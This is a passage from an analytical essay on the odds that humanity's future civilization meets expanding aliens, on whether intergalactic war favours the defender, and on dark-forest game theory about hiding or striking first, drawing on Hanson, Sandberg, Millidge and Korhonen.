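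This result depends heavily on treating the fraction of civilizations that expand as fixed. Self-indication favours universes with many civilizations like humanity, whether or not they go on to expand. If the fraction that expands could be extremely small, self-indication mainly supports a universe with many quiet civilizations, and expanding ones could still be rare.

Self-indication also faces a well-known objection. Suppose physicists have two equally good theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. Someone who accepts self-indication should be almost certain of the theory with more observers before anyone does an experiment. Many philosophers find this absurd, though self-sampling leads to strange conclusions too.

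Tristan Cook's 2022 report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, applies both assumptions and a decision-theoretic approach that Finnveden used in 2019. Under some decision theories, people should choose as though they were also choosing for every exact copy of themselves elsewhere. Their choice matters more in a universe with many copies, so it can make sense to act as if civilizations are common without believing that they are. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, a 2025 forum post, quotes Jim Buhler's summary that Hanson and Cook both estimate that humanity's descendants will eventually meet an expanding civilization if they spread out, and that aliens will take this part of the universe if they don't.

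### Why humans are not themselves grabby aliens

*The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, a 2023 draft by Walter Barta, argues against the grabby aliens model using self-sampling, which treats humanity as a random draw from all observers. The model's deadline makes humanity's date typical by removing the later observers who would have evolved near red dwarfs, the smallest and longest-lived stars. But civilizations that hold most of the universe for a very long time would presumably contain most of its observers, so humanity should probably be part of one. Because it isn't, its position is surprising again under the model.

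The best reply is that the reference class should include only civilizations that arise on their own planets. The hard-steps formula predicts the dates of independent origins and doesn't apply to settlers, so there is some reason to compare humanity only with other independent origins. Barta objects that this restriction is arbitrary. If knowing that humans aren't settlers justifies excluding settlers, then knowing that humans don't live near a red dwarf should also justify excluding observers who do. Humanity would be typical in a reference class of civilizations that arose near yellow stars like the Sun, so there would be no puzzle to explain.

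There is no agreed rule for choosing the right reference class, which weakens the case for a deadline but does not refute it. Self-indication avoids the dispute because only observers with the same evidence as humans count, whatever else the universe contains.

Barta also considers whether expanding civilizations might contain few or no observers, for example because they consist of automated machines. He finds this idea unattractive because even a very low birth rate would produce a large population over such distances. But it would remove his paradox, and it is consistent with the probes that Armstrong and Sandberg describe. Unconscious machines could take as many galaxies from a singleton as any other rival could.

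### The chance that nobody else exists

The most important argument on the other side starts from how little anyone knows about the origin of life. Astronomers usually estimate the number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets that develop life and how long a civilization remains detectable on average. Most users of the equation choose one best guess for each factor. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) show how misleading this can be in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*.

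"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a simple example in which the chance that a given star has a civilization is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor has its average value of 0.1, that chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about a hundred civilizations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10^44. But if all nine factors vary at random across their ranges, the galaxy is empty about 21 per cent of the time, because a few factors are often small together and the product is then far below one in a billion. The average number of civilizations is the same in both calculations, but in the second much of it comes from a minority of crowded galaxies.

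Sandberg and colleagues first randomly combined published guesses for the factors in the Drake equation. Most of these guesses are optimistic, and 64 per cent of the published totals exceed a hundred detectable civilizations in the Milky Way. The recombined estimates still gave a 30 per cent chance that humans are alone in the galaxy and a 10 per cent chance that they are alone in the observable universe.

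The team then chose its own ranges. The widest is for the origin of life, which may require a long series of unlikely chemical events in a particular kind of place. The team's middle estimate was that life arises once per habitable planet, which favours the existence of other civilizations, but with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. These ranges gave a mean of 27 million civilizations in the galaxy and a median of 0.32. They also gave a 52 per cent chance that humans are alone in the galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that they are alone in the observable universe.

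The second of these figures depends almost entirely on the width of that range. Making the origin of life ten orders of magnitude more likely hardly changes it, and setting every other factor to its most optimistic published value still leaves a 32 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. But if the standard deviation were 10 orders of magnitude instead of 50, the 38 per cent would fall to about 10 per cent. Sandberg and colleagues defend the wider range because small changes in the number of molecules that must come together by chance produce enormous changes in how long life takes to arise. The wider range seems to describe current ignorance correctly, but a plausible chemical route from simple molecules to living cells would narrow it considerably.

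Sandberg and colleagues also don't use self-indication, which gives theories extra weight for making humanity's existence more likely. Using it would raise the chance that others exist from 62 per cent to nearly 100, because universes in which life almost never arises contain almost no observers. Their 38 per cent chance that humanity is alone therefore depends on leaving out evidence that supporters of self-indication consider decisive.

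### What astronomers have ruled out

These percentages don't yet account for the fact that nobody has found any sign of other civilizations. How much that absence of evidence matters depends on how far a civilization's effects would reach. Radio signals like those people ordinarily produce are detectable only within about 60 light-years, and a search of 1,000 stars that finds nothing raises the chance that we are alone in the observable universe by only one percentage point, to 39 per cent.

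An infrared telescope can search much farther. A civilization that used a large share of its galaxy's starlight would release most of that energy as heat, so the galaxy would look faint in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared. According to Sandberg and colleagues, an infrared search called the Ĝ survey examined about 100,000 galaxies and found none in which a civilization could be using more than 85 per cent of the starlight. Only a few could contain one using more than 50 per cent. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that engineering on this scale is possible, and that 1 per cent of civilizations would achieve it if it is. The survey then raises the chance that we are alone in the observable universe to 54 per cent.

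If the 100,000 galaxies were independent of one another, finding no such civilization in them would imply that fewer than about one in 33,000 galaxies contains one. But a civilization that spreads between galaxies would occupy whole regions, so a sample of relatively nearby galaxies is more like a few independent tests than 100,000.

The search is also best at detecting slow expansion, since a frontier moving at almost the speed of light arrives soon after the first light that could reveal it. The survey is therefore good evidence against civilizations that fill their own galaxy and stop, or that spread slowly. It is weak evidence against the fast-expanding ones in the grabby aliens model, and no evidence against a civilization that uses only a few per cent of its starlight.

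The lack of visible settlement in the Milky Way is much stronger evidence. Most estimates put the time needed to settle the whole galaxy at around ten million years, about a thousandth of its age. If earlier civilizations would have settled it permanently, their absence raises the chance that we are alone in the observable universe to 85 per cent, because it rules out nearly all the optimistic estimates, in which the galaxy has had many civilizations, but not the pessimistic ones. One civilization per galaxy is only about ten orders of magnitude more than one per observable universe, and the pessimistic estimates extend far below that, so most of the remaining probability is on there being no other civilizations in the observable universe.

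### Expansion without visible change

These searches would miss a civilization that expanded without obviously altering stars or galaxies. Sergey Ivliev's *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* describes how a civilization could do this once it has industry in space that AI systems can run and repair with little help. It could send a 10-kilogram probe to another star at 1 per cent of light speed. Each launch would use about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a square kilometre of solar collectors in space could gather in less than half a day. One launch per year would reach 10,000 nearby star systems over 10,000 years. If each successful probe built two or three more from local material, there would be a million to a billion probes within a few million years.

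Ivliev expects such a civilization to spread for safety and knowledge. It would want copies of its records, and perhaps of its biology, in many places in case of disaster at home. None of this requires capturing the light of whole stars. It might also limit how fast its probes multiply, because uncontrolled replication would be dangerous. Other possible motives are keeping a scattered civilization united, studying younger ones, or hiding from enemies.

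Quiet expansion could undermine more of the grabby aliens model than its estimate of frontier speed. If the expanding civilization let new ones arise in its territory, there would be no deadline for them to appear, so the model could not use one to explain when humanity appeared. Most civilizations at humanity's stage might then live in territory that another civilization already controlled, since that territory would keep producing them. This would be worse for a singleton than what the grabby aliens model predicts, because its rival would be here before it started.

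The main difficulty with this hypothesis is that every part of such a civilization would have to show restraint, or the rest would have to impose it, for perhaps billions of years. If even one group used its stars fully, it would be visible. A civilization that was itself a singleton could perhaps maintain this restraint, but the hypothesis requires every such civilization to do so, or at least every one where astronomers have looked.

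Ivliev argues that if even one old civilization had reached this stage in the part of the galaxy that could reach the Sun, its machines should be in or near the Solar System. Because nobody has found any, he concludes that there probably was no such civilization. This seems too strong, since no existing telescope could detect a 10-kilogram object lying on an asteroid. His argument also covers only part of one galaxy. A singleton's rivals could start in any of billions of other galaxies, and slow probes of the kind he describes would never cross the distance from most of them.

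### How probable a rival within reach is

The 2025 forum post on space-faring civilizations quotes two philosophers who disagree. William MacAskill writes that one could reasonably give a 90 per cent probability to aliens settling the star systems that humanity's descendants would otherwise settle. Ord replies that we are more likely to be alone in the part of the universe we can affect, though he considers rivals quite plausible. The arguments above allow an even wider range of probabilities.

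Sandberg and colleagues' approach produces the lowest estimates. If the only evidence is the searches of nearby stars, it gives a 61 per cent chance that another civilization exists in the observable universe. But many of those civilizations would be in galaxies that, like ours, nobody has settled, so they must be ones that don't expand and wouldn't be rivals. The chance that an expanding civilization exists is about 15 per cent, the estimate that takes the unsettled Milky Way into account. The reachable universe contains less than a twentieth of the observable galaxies, but this lowers the estimate only slightly, because a factor of twenty is small compared with the uncertainty about the origin of life.

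The self-indication assumption gives the highest probabilities that such civilizations exist, above 99 per cent if a fixed and reasonably large fraction of civilizations expand. The grabby aliens model also makes rivals very probable, but only if there is at least one hard step, planets around small stars can be habitable, and the reference class excludes settlers. Without the hard steps, Olson's model allows anywhere from no rivals to the model's maximum number.

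Most of the gap between 15 and 99 per cent comes from a philosophical disagreement, which astronomical observation cannot settle, about whether humanity's existence is evidence that civilizations are common. For someone who rejects self-indication, the answer depends mostly on how often life begins. Finding a second independent origin of life, even microbes on Mars, would rule out most of the extremely low estimates that make it likely that we are alone.

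## Whether one galactic civilization could conquer another

If a rival civilization exists and keeps expanding, Earth's singleton may eventually share a border with it. War between them would be defence-dominant if holding a region took far fewer resources than capturing it. In that case, each civilization would keep what it settles, and the singleton would lose only the space that others reach first. Otherwise, the singleton could lose everything it has settled, or take what its neighbours have.

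The balance between attack and defence matters even if nobody fights. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, models two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Peace is the only outcome when defence has an extreme advantage, and war is the only outcome when attack does. Even while peace lasts, both states become poorer as attack gets easier, because they must spend more on arms to deter each other.

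The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in November 2025 that war between mature galactic civilizations strongly favours the defender. Rob Wiblin presented the argument in a 2026 video for the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. Both imagine two civilizations in neighbouring galaxies 2.5 million light-years apart, about the distance from the Milky Way to Andromeda. Each civilization uses the energy of every star in its galaxy and has nothing useful left to invent, and neither can travel faster than light or through wormholes. Distance helps the defender, so a war between galaxies this close is near the best case for an attacker.

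### Lasers

A civilization that has surrounded its stars with solar collectors could use their energy to power lasers. Wiblin estimates that many such lasers firing together could deliver 10^35 watts, the output of about 260 million Suns, to a planet-sized target in the next galaxy. Blowing Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 10^32 joules. Wiblin says the lasers would do this in a few microseconds, but at 10^35 watts it would take about a millisecond. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, since the Sun alone emits that much energy in three days. The target would also get no warning, because no signal can arrive before the laser light.

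Focusing the beam is harder than Millidge suggests. He proposes transmitters thousands of kilometres wide that hit targets a few hundred kilometres across. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned critique of his argument, objects that the beam would spread out too much on the way. The standard formula for the radius of the spot is

*r* = 1.22 *λL*/*D*,

where *λ* is the wavelength, *L* the distance and *D* the width of the mirror. With infrared light of one micrometre, a mirror 5,000 kilometres wide would spread its beam over a disc nearly 12 million kilometres across. To concentrate the beam on a disc the size of Earth, the mirror would have to be about 4.5 million kilometres wide, or three times as wide as the Sun.

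The critique, in turn, overestimates the required width of the mirror at 100 to 1,000 times the distance from Earth to the Sun, a figure that doesn't follow from the formula. A mirror 4.5 million kilometres wide would have less than a ten-thousandth of the area of a sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance, so a civilization that can enclose its stars could presumably build one.

Aiming is the more serious difficulty. The attacker sees each target where it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. A star's motion is fairly predictable over those five million years, but a habitat with an engine can change course. Suppose a habitat changes its speed by one metre per second just after emitting the light that the attacker sees. If we ignore gravity, it will be about 1,000 times the Earth–Sun distance from its expected position when the beam arrives. Covering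 the area where it could be would take about 600 trillion beams as wide as Earth, and a single beam wide enough to cover that area would be too weak to do much harm.

Millidge and Wiblin therefore recommend that a defender remove the hydrogen from its stars and share it among billions of habitats, which would carry enough fuel for billions of years and change their orbits at random. The critique objects that scattered habitats give off as much waste heat as concentrated ones. That is true if they use the same amount of energy, but an attacker who can see the heat still sees it 2.5 million years late. Millidge concedes that dispersal wastes some energy and that computers scattered across a galaxy can't work together as quickly as computers in one place.

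At much greater distances, even planets become hard to hit. Planetary orbits are slightly chaotic, so a tiny error in measuring Earth's present position grows to the size of its orbit within about 100 million years. Wiblin is wrong to call Earth's orbit predictable for billions of years. An attacker as far away as the grabby aliens model suggests couldn't predict where in its orbit a planet would be.

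### Projectiles

Solid projectiles can hit moving targets. Wiblin describes objects launched at a large fraction of the speed of light, which need no explosives because the impact alone releases so much energy. They could carry sensors and small engines, survey the defender's galaxy during the last tens of thousands of years of flight, and steer towards a chosen habitat until they hit it.

But the light from a launch arrives before the projectile does. At 90 per cent of light speed, a projectile needs about 2.78 million years to travel 2.5 million light-years, so it arrives about 280,000 years after the light of its launch. (Wiblin gives up to 250,000 years.) If the defender misses the launch and first detects the projectile by light that left it 1,000 light-years away, the defender still has about 111 years to respond. At 99 per cent of light speed, these warning times fall to about 25,000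 years and ten years, but each tonne takes nearly five times as much energy to launch.

Dust also does more damage to faster projectiles. Sandberg estimates whether a probe would survive hitting dust by comparing the energy of the impact with the energy that holds the probe's material together. By this estimate, a one-milligram grain could shatter a projectile of about 1.8 tonnes moving at 90 per cent of light speed. Wiblin suggests that defenders could spread thin clouds of dust along the likely routes. The fragments would keep most of their speed and could still do damage, but they couldn't steer.

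A defender who sees a projectile coming only has to make it miss. A laser can vaporize part of the projectile's surface, which blinds its sensors and pushes it sideways. If the push changes its sideways speed by one metre per second a year before impact, the projectile will miss by more than 30,000 kilometres unless it can correct its course.

Launching a million-tonne projectile at 90 per cent of light speed takes about 10^26 joules. The critique describes deflection as energy-intensive, but its own estimate for deflecting a projectile of that mass is about 10^20 joules, so the attacker would use about a million times as much energy as the defender.

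The defender's advantage depends on detecting the projectiles in time. An attacker could keep them cold and dark, hide their launches among the other activity of a busy galaxy, and split each projectile into many small warheads near its target. Millidge expects the defender to detect them anyway, because large fast objects are very unusual in the space between galaxies and a mature civilization could place sensors far outside its own. This is the least certain part of his argument, since nobody knows how well such a civilization could hide or find a cold object.

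### Invasion fleets

Lasers and projectiles can destroy a civilization's property, but to take a galaxy an attacker has to land something there, and it must first slow down. Launchers at home can accelerate a ship, but there is nothing at the other end to stop it. The ship has to carry fuel for braking, and more fuel to slow down the fuel that it hasn't yet burned. Wiblin says that this roughly doubles what the ship has to carry. Sandberg's formula gives a much higher cost for most rockets. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at speed *w*, each tonne that arrives requires at least

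e^((*c*/*w*) artanh(*v*/*c*))

tonnes at launch, where *v* is the ship's speed and *c* the speed of light. The table applies the formula to a perfect rocket, whose exhaust is pure light, and to a fusion rocket with an exhaust speed of 11.9 per cent of light speed.

| Speed of travel | Warning if seen at launch (years) | Launch mass per tonne delivered, perfect rocket (tonnes) | Launch mass per tonne delivered, fusion rocket (tonnes) |
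|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 2.5 million | 1.7 | 100 |
| 90% of light speed | 280,000 | 4.4 | 240,000 |
| 99% of light speed | 25,000 | 14 | 4.6 billion |

The amount of fuel an attack requires may not decide its outcome. A ship could brake with little or no fuel by using a magnetic sail, a large magnetic field that drags against the thin gas in space. But braking would still release the energy of the ship's motion, and Wiblin expects the defender to see it. He compares a braking fleet to a giant beacon that shines at the enemy for thousands of years. When the fleet arrived, it would face a civilization with all its industry close at hand, while the fleet's reinforcements would be millions of years away.

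A small enough ship might be hard to detect as it slows down. Slowing Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator from 90 per cent of light speed over a thousand years would release about 110 kilowatts on average, roughly the power of a car engine, plus whatever the braking equipment gave off. That would be much harder to detect from light-years away than a fleet.

Wiblin regards self-replicating probes as the attacker's best long-term option. If one got through, it could build weapons from local material and fire at targets a few thousand light-years away instead of millions. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, such machines could dismantle a planet like Mercury in a few decades, while a call for help could take tens of thousands of years to cross the galaxy. The defender would need sensors and weapons near every useful body of matter that worked almost perfectly, even during a bombardment.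 This would be easier for a civilization that already used all the matter in its galaxy than for one that had left most of it untouched.

### Destroying what one cannot hold

Wiblin concludes that conquest would usually use up more resources than it gained. In his example, a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would make more by converting and defending its own galaxy than by using matter and energy to fight for the next one.

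Sandberg also argues that a defender could deter an invader who would win every battle. A mature civilization could convert the matter in any region it was about to lose into energy and let that energy escape into space. The invader would then use up resources on the war and gain nothing. An invader who wanted only resources and expected this response would have no reason to attack. Sandberg therefore treats claimed resources as safe from conquest in his calculations.

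The defender would have to be willing to carry out the threat. It loses little by destroying a region it would lose anyway, but the invader could offer to let the inhabitants keep part of the region in exchange for the rest. They might then prefer to surrender.

The destruction would also have to be fast. At its present output, the Sun would take about 15 trillion years to radiate away all its mass. A defender with even 280,000 years' warning would need a method more than 50 million times faster. Sandberg assumes that mature civilizations can convert mass into energy freely, but nobody knows how to do this to a star. A defender could more plausibly threaten to destroy matter it has already put into habitats and fuel stores.

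### Wars along a shared border

Hanson's *An Alien War Nightmare* (2022) describes how a grabby civilization might still conquer its neighbour. Hanson agrees that weapons fired from far away are useless against targets that move unpredictably, and concludes that the side with more military resources nearby would tend to win each local conflict. If the parts of a civilization trust one another no more than they trust strangers, they will arm equally against all their neighbours, so the border between two civilizations will be no more dangerous than anywhere else.

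If a common origin helps the parts of a civilization cooperate, as it presumably would under a singleton, they can expect most of the danger to come from the border and can send resources there. The side that draws more resources from its interior, or moves them faster, may eventually assemble an overwhelming force. Unless defence has a large advantage, that side could then take territory, perhaps without a battle if the other side flees or surrenders. Hanson adds that where three equal civilizations meet, two could ally against the third, so each might try to seem similar to the others to attract allies.

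He calls this a nightmare mainly because of the waste. Young civilizations would have to decide how much to prepare long before they knew anything about their neighbours. Fear could lead them to spend most of their resources on border forces, and if two well-prepared civilizations met, nearly all of that spending might be useless. For this to happen, civilizations must plan very far ahead, and military resources must be easy to move quickly but hard to return to civilian use. Governments must also be strong enough to tax the interior but too weak to stop their own side from fleeing or surrendering.

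Hanson thinks that moving resources faster than about 2 per cent of light speed may itself take enormous resources. He suggests that an army advancing at that speed could still take all of a neighbour's territory in the hundred billion years or so before galaxy clusters lose contact. But he doesn't seem to allow for the expansion of space during the advance. The distance an army can cover, like that of settlers, is proportional to its speed. At 2 per cent of light speed, it could cover only about 330 million light-years in today's distances, which is less than half the width of a territory of a million galaxies.

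However, armies might be able to move faster than Hanson assumes. By Sandberg's formula, a fusion rocket that brakes from 10 per cent of light speed needs a launch mass of only about 2.3 tonnes for each tonne delivered, and an advance at that speed could cover more than 1.5 billion light-years. Slow transport is therefore not enough to protect the interior of a civilization, whose safety depends mostly on how strongly war favours the defender.

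Whether one galactic civilization could conquer another depends on the distance between them. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg says that everything in orbit around Earth is close and moves fast, so lasers, missiles and debris are all very dangerous. Someone on Mars would have months to avoid a missile from Earth. Sandberg is less sure about war between stars, because better transport could make neighbouring systems easy to reach. He expects peace on the largest scales, because the expansion of space is carrying everything apart.

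Millidge also thinks that attack and defence are more evenly matched between neighbouring stars than between galaxies, because lasers are much more dangerous when the targeting information is only years or centuries old. He expects short wars in galaxies that two civilizations reach at about the same time. Few galaxies would be this close to a border. If a territory of a million galaxies is a cube with 100 along each edge, about 6 per cent are on the surface. To advance farther, the attacker would usually have to cross hundreds of thousands or millions of light-years before each new conquest.

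### Unequal opponents and other motives

Millidge and Wiblin assume two equally capable sides. Contrary to the critique, this doesn't make their argument circular, because each side could still be able to destroy the other. But there is no particular reason to expect equal opponents, since a singleton might meet a rival that began expanding a billion years earlier.

Such a rival might not have better weapons. Hanson guesses that a grabby civilization comes close to the best possible technology within a few million years, after which more time brings more territory but little new knowledge. The extra territory could still be enough to defeat a smaller civilization. By the critique's figures, deflecting projectiles takes fewer resources than launching them, but a civilization with a million galaxies could cancel that advantage by using a million times the resources of a civilization with one.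 Anything sent from its farthest galaxies would take hundreds of millions of years to arrive, but a patient attacker could time everything to arrive together. A singleton that still held only a few galaxies when it met such a rival could not rely on the defender's advantage.

Frontier settlements would also be new when the two civilizations met. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross a galaxy like the Milky Way, so settlers would need at least that long to occupy one and connect its defences. If both sides had only just arrived, neither would have an advantage. But a rival that had held a neighbouring galaxy for a long time could attack before the newcomers were ready.

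The economic arguments also do not apply to an attacker who wants to destroy the other civilization as an end in itself. Sandberg's example in the interview is a civilization of radical negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering and believe their neighbours are causing it. They would be willing to fight a war that brought them no resources, and a defender who destroyed its own resources would be doing what they wanted. Millidge thinks such an attacker could continue a bombardment almost indefinitely.

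Wiblin replies that the war would be visible across the universe and might provoke others to intervene, and that negotiation could often achieve the same aim with fewer resources. Intervention would be slow and uncertain, for the same reasons that make distant colonies hard to police. Negotiation is more promising if the attacker objects to something specific that the defender could stop doing.

All these conclusions could change if known physics is incomplete. A wormhole could let an attacker land one small probe and then bring an army through, though the defender could also use wormholes to move its forces. Vacuum decay could destroy a region as large as the reachable universe, though Sandberg calls even this a local problem because the expansion of the universe would stop it from reaching everything. It would also kill whoever triggered it, so only an accident or an attacker willing to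 die could cause it.

Millidge's conclusion that neither civilization could profitably take the other's galaxies seems likely to be right if the two are equals and both have had time to prepare. It still holds after the corrections to his figures for lasers, and it doesn't depend on the threat to destroy resources that Sandberg describes. But equals might be able to do each other serious damage, depending on how well they could detect projectiles and small replicators.

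### A civilization around one star

Humanity has none of the protections that these arguments assume. It lives on one planet in a predictable orbit and has no way to detect or deflect an attack from another galaxy. The full output of a star like the Sun would boil away Earth's oceans in about ten seconds if all of it went into heating them.

Settling Mars or surrounding the Sun with collectors would not help much, because an attacker could predict where those would be too. The launch swarm that Armstrong and Sandberg describe would be just as exposed, so one well-aimed strike could destroy a singleton that was ready to settle the universe. Wiblin thinks people could almost certainly place backups of civilization in random orbits around the Solar System within a thousand years. These would be much harder to hit, but would offer far less protection than the defences of a mature galaxy.

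He considers an attack before then very unlikely, because nobody has destroyed Earth in the past billion years. If attacks happen at a constant average rate, a billion years without one suggests a chance of roughly one in a million for the next thousand years. But observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however common such attacks are, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

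It also reveals little about attackers who ignore simple life and respond only to industry. Telescopes in other galaxies could have detected life on Earth for hundreds of millions of years, but large-scale industry is only about 200 years old, so its light has travelled only about 200 light-years. An attacker in Andromeda who struck as soon as they saw it could not hit Earth for another five million years. Only an attacker within about 600 light-years could see Earth's industry and hit Earth within the next thousand years.

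An attacker could be that close if it had already spread machines through the galaxy. The science-fiction writer Charles Stross has suggested that a hostile civilization could send out one self-replicating probe, whose copies would destroy any planet that showed signs of technology. Hanson replied in a 2015 post that this arrangement would be unstable. Some of the machines would try rapid growth in a region they seemed to control, and once one succeeded on a large enough scale, the others could do little to stop it. The galaxy would then probably look settled, which it doesn't. His reply assumes that the machines can change their strategy, and careful designers might be able to prevent that.

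If mature civilizations are very hard to conquer, anyone who wants to eliminate a future competitor has to do it while the competitor is still young. The essay *Colder Wars* goes further, arguing that the fear of retaliation will not prevent attacks in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost certain.

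## Dark forest reasoning and the case for hiding

The best-known argument for pre-emptive strikes comes from Liu Cixin's 2008 science-fiction novel *The Dark Forest*. It compares the universe to a forest at night in which every civilization is an armed hunter. A hunter who makes a noise may be shot, and one who finds another can't tell whether they are dangerous, so each keeps quiet and shoots first. If this is right, a singleton that expanded openly would invite attack from civilizations that nobody on Earth has detected.

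### The argument and its forerunners

Dark forest reasoning has four premises:

1. Survival is every civilization's first need.
2. Civilizations keep growing, but the matter available to them is finite.
3. No civilization can verify another's intentions across light-years.
4. A weak civilization may overtake a strong one before news of its progress arrives.

Civilizations have reason to fight because they want to survive and resources are finite. Because they can't verify each other's intentions, they also face what Liu calls a chain of suspicion. Even if two civilizations are both peaceful, neither knows whether the other is peaceful or sees it as peaceful, and each knows that a frightened neighbour might attack.

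The fourth premise makes waiting dangerous. Liu calls rapid progress a "technological explosion" and notes that human technology developed in about 300 years. A civilization 300 light-years away would see Earth as it was before most of that progress, and anything it sent would take at least another 300 years to arrive.

The conclusion also needs a fifth premise, that a strike can destroy its target completely, using few resources and without exposing the attacker. Otherwise, striking first may create the hostile civilization that the attacker feared.

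Similar ideas predate Liu's novel. David Brin's "The Great Silence" (1983) discussed hostility as one possible reason nobody has found other civilizations. *The Killing Star*, a 1995 novel by Charles Pellegrino and George Zebrowski, imagines aliens who destroy other species before they can become a threat.

Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, compares this reasoning with early American thinking about nuclear war. In 1954, a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to start a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough hydrogen bombs to threaten the United States. The argument was that war would come eventually, and a later war would be worse. Korhonen calls this mathematically sound, but it fails if the yearly chance of war falls quickly enough. If the chance is 1 per cent in the first year and halves every 20 years, the total chance over all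 future time is only about 25 per cent.

### A game of hiding, revealing and striking

A simple game with made-up numbers shows when these premises lead to war. Two civilizations know that they are neighbours but not exactly where the other is. Each makes one choice without knowing the other's:

- Hide: stay silent and attack nobody.
- Reveal: broadcast its position.
- Strike: stay silent and destroy the other if it can find it.

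A civilization's neighbour always finds it if it broadcasts, and finds it 20 per cent of the time if it stays silent. Survival is worth 10 points and destruction 0. If both reveal themselves, they exchange knowledge worth 2 extra points to each. Destroying the neighbour brings a net benefit *b*, the value of removing a possible future threat minus the points lost by striking. If both strike and find each other, each has an even chance of hitting first.

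The table gives one civilization's average score when *b* is 1.

| Its own choice | Neighbour hides | Neighbour reveals | Neighbour strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Reveal | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| Strike | 10.2 | 11 | 8.4 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither side could improve on by changing its own choice alone. This game has two equilibria, one in which both civilizations reveal themselves and score 12 each, and one in which both strike and score 8.4 each. Both would prefer the peaceful outcome, but revealing oneself to an attacker is fatal. A civilization that expects its neighbour either to reveal itself or to strike should therefore strike if it puts the chance of a strike above about 11 per cent.

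This is a Hobbesian trap, in which each side attacks only because it fears that the other will. If *b* is above 2, there is no peaceful equilibrium, because striking is best whatever the neighbour does. If *b* is between about −1.1 and 2, both peace and war are possible. Below that, mutual strikes are not an equilibrium. Fear can therefore cause a war even when destroying the neighbour would be a slight net loss.

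In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) reach a similar conclusion without explicit payoffs. They argue that words get their meaning from how people use them in a shared situation, so two civilizations that only exchange signals could never learn to understand each other. Unable to communicate, both may attack as the less risky option, which is why Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis consider an alien civilization's location dangerous information. Translation alone wouldn't remove the danger, though, because a hostile civilization could also claim to be peaceful.

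*Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) simulates civilizations whose technology grows slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. At each step, one randomly chosen civilization can hide, attack or do nothing. Attacking carries a penalty that mainly represents moral reluctance. Civilizations that care only about themselves always create a warlike universe. Those that also value others sometimes strike first when they are unsure what a growing neighbour wants.

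The simulation makes attacking unrealistically easy. Every civilization knows where the others are, so hiding conceals only how advanced it is. Attacks arrive instantly, always destroy a weaker target and never provoke revenge. The results are good evidence that uncertainty can start a war under these conditions, but the conditions leave out most of what might deter an attacker.

### Retaliation and uncertain success

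Korhonen argues that a civilization has no security reason to destroy a neighbour that can never harm it. An attacker with such a reason must therefore be vulnerable, and a vulnerable attacker has to worry about retaliation. To escape it, the attacker must find every important target, hit them all, permanently destroy the victim's ability to respond, and avoid provoking anyone else. The chance of punishment is then

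*P* = 1 − *P*(found) × *P*(hit) × *P*(destroyed) × *P*(no one else responds).

The chance of punishment is 18.5 per cent if each of the four probabilities is 95 per cent, and 34 per cent if each is 90 per cent. Korhonen doesn't claim to know the real values.

Suppose that punishment always destroys the attacker in the game above. If the risk of punishment is 18.5 per cent, striking a neighbour that strikes scores 8.01 points, and hiding from it scores 8. At 34 per cent, striking scores less than hiding, so mutual strikes are no longer an equilibrium. Punishment can therefore deter an attack without being certain to follow it. The deterrent would have to be stronger if the neighbour seemed more dangerous, because *b* would be larger.

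Even 90 per cent confidence may be hard to reach, because the attacker's information is so old. If the Milky Way had a million evenly spread civilizations, neighbours would be about 200 light-years apart. A strike would arrive at least 400 years after the light that prompted it left the target. With 100,000 civilizations, the delay would be nearly 900 years. In that time the target could build hidden habitats or send ships to other stars.

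A few survivors might be enough to ruin the plan. At a growth rate of 1 per cent per year, 5,000 people could grow to seven billion in about 1,400 years (Korhonen writes little more than 700), which is still a very short time for a civilization that wanted permanent safety. The survivors would also know that someone was willing to exterminate them, although they could retaliate only if they worked out who it was.

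The target might also be stronger than it looks. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century invader who approaches a modern beach resort, sees sailing boats and concludes that his warship is safe. An advanced civilization could imitate a primitive one to draw out dangerous neighbours and destroy them. An attacker who knows this has a reason to hesitate before firing at the source of any weak signal.

### Unseen observers

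The two-player game leaves out other civilizations, which Korhonen expects to regard an unprovoked attacker as a threat and perhaps strike it first. He argues that attacking is risky at any distance, because the victim has time to prepare if civilizations are far apart, and there are probably many witnesses if they are close together. The witnesses could include the attacker's own colonies, which might fear being next.

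In *Saved by the Dark Forest*, Jebari and Asker (2024) also think that a larger number of civilizations could make peace more likely. Finding one nearby would suggest that many others exist unseen, and perhaps that something prevents them from attacking. If both sides reasoned this way, neither would expect an attack, and they would avoid the trap. The argument is incomplete without an explanation of what prevents attacks, since two young civilizations might have survived only because nobody had noticed them yet.

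Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examines sixteen treatments of the decision to strike and finds that ten assume a known set of players. In his model, a civilization can never be certain that it has found everyone nearby. An undetected civilization may attack it, attack its neighbour or help it, possibly in response to its choice of whether to strike.

Suppose that striking would give a civilization *m* more units of expected survival time than doing nothing if nobody else acted, and that the actions of unseen civilizations could at worst make it *L* units worse. If there is a chance *w* that they act, striking is sure to have the better average result only when (1 − *w*)*m* is at least *wL*. The highest acceptable value of *w* is therefore

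*w* = *m*/(*m* + *L*).

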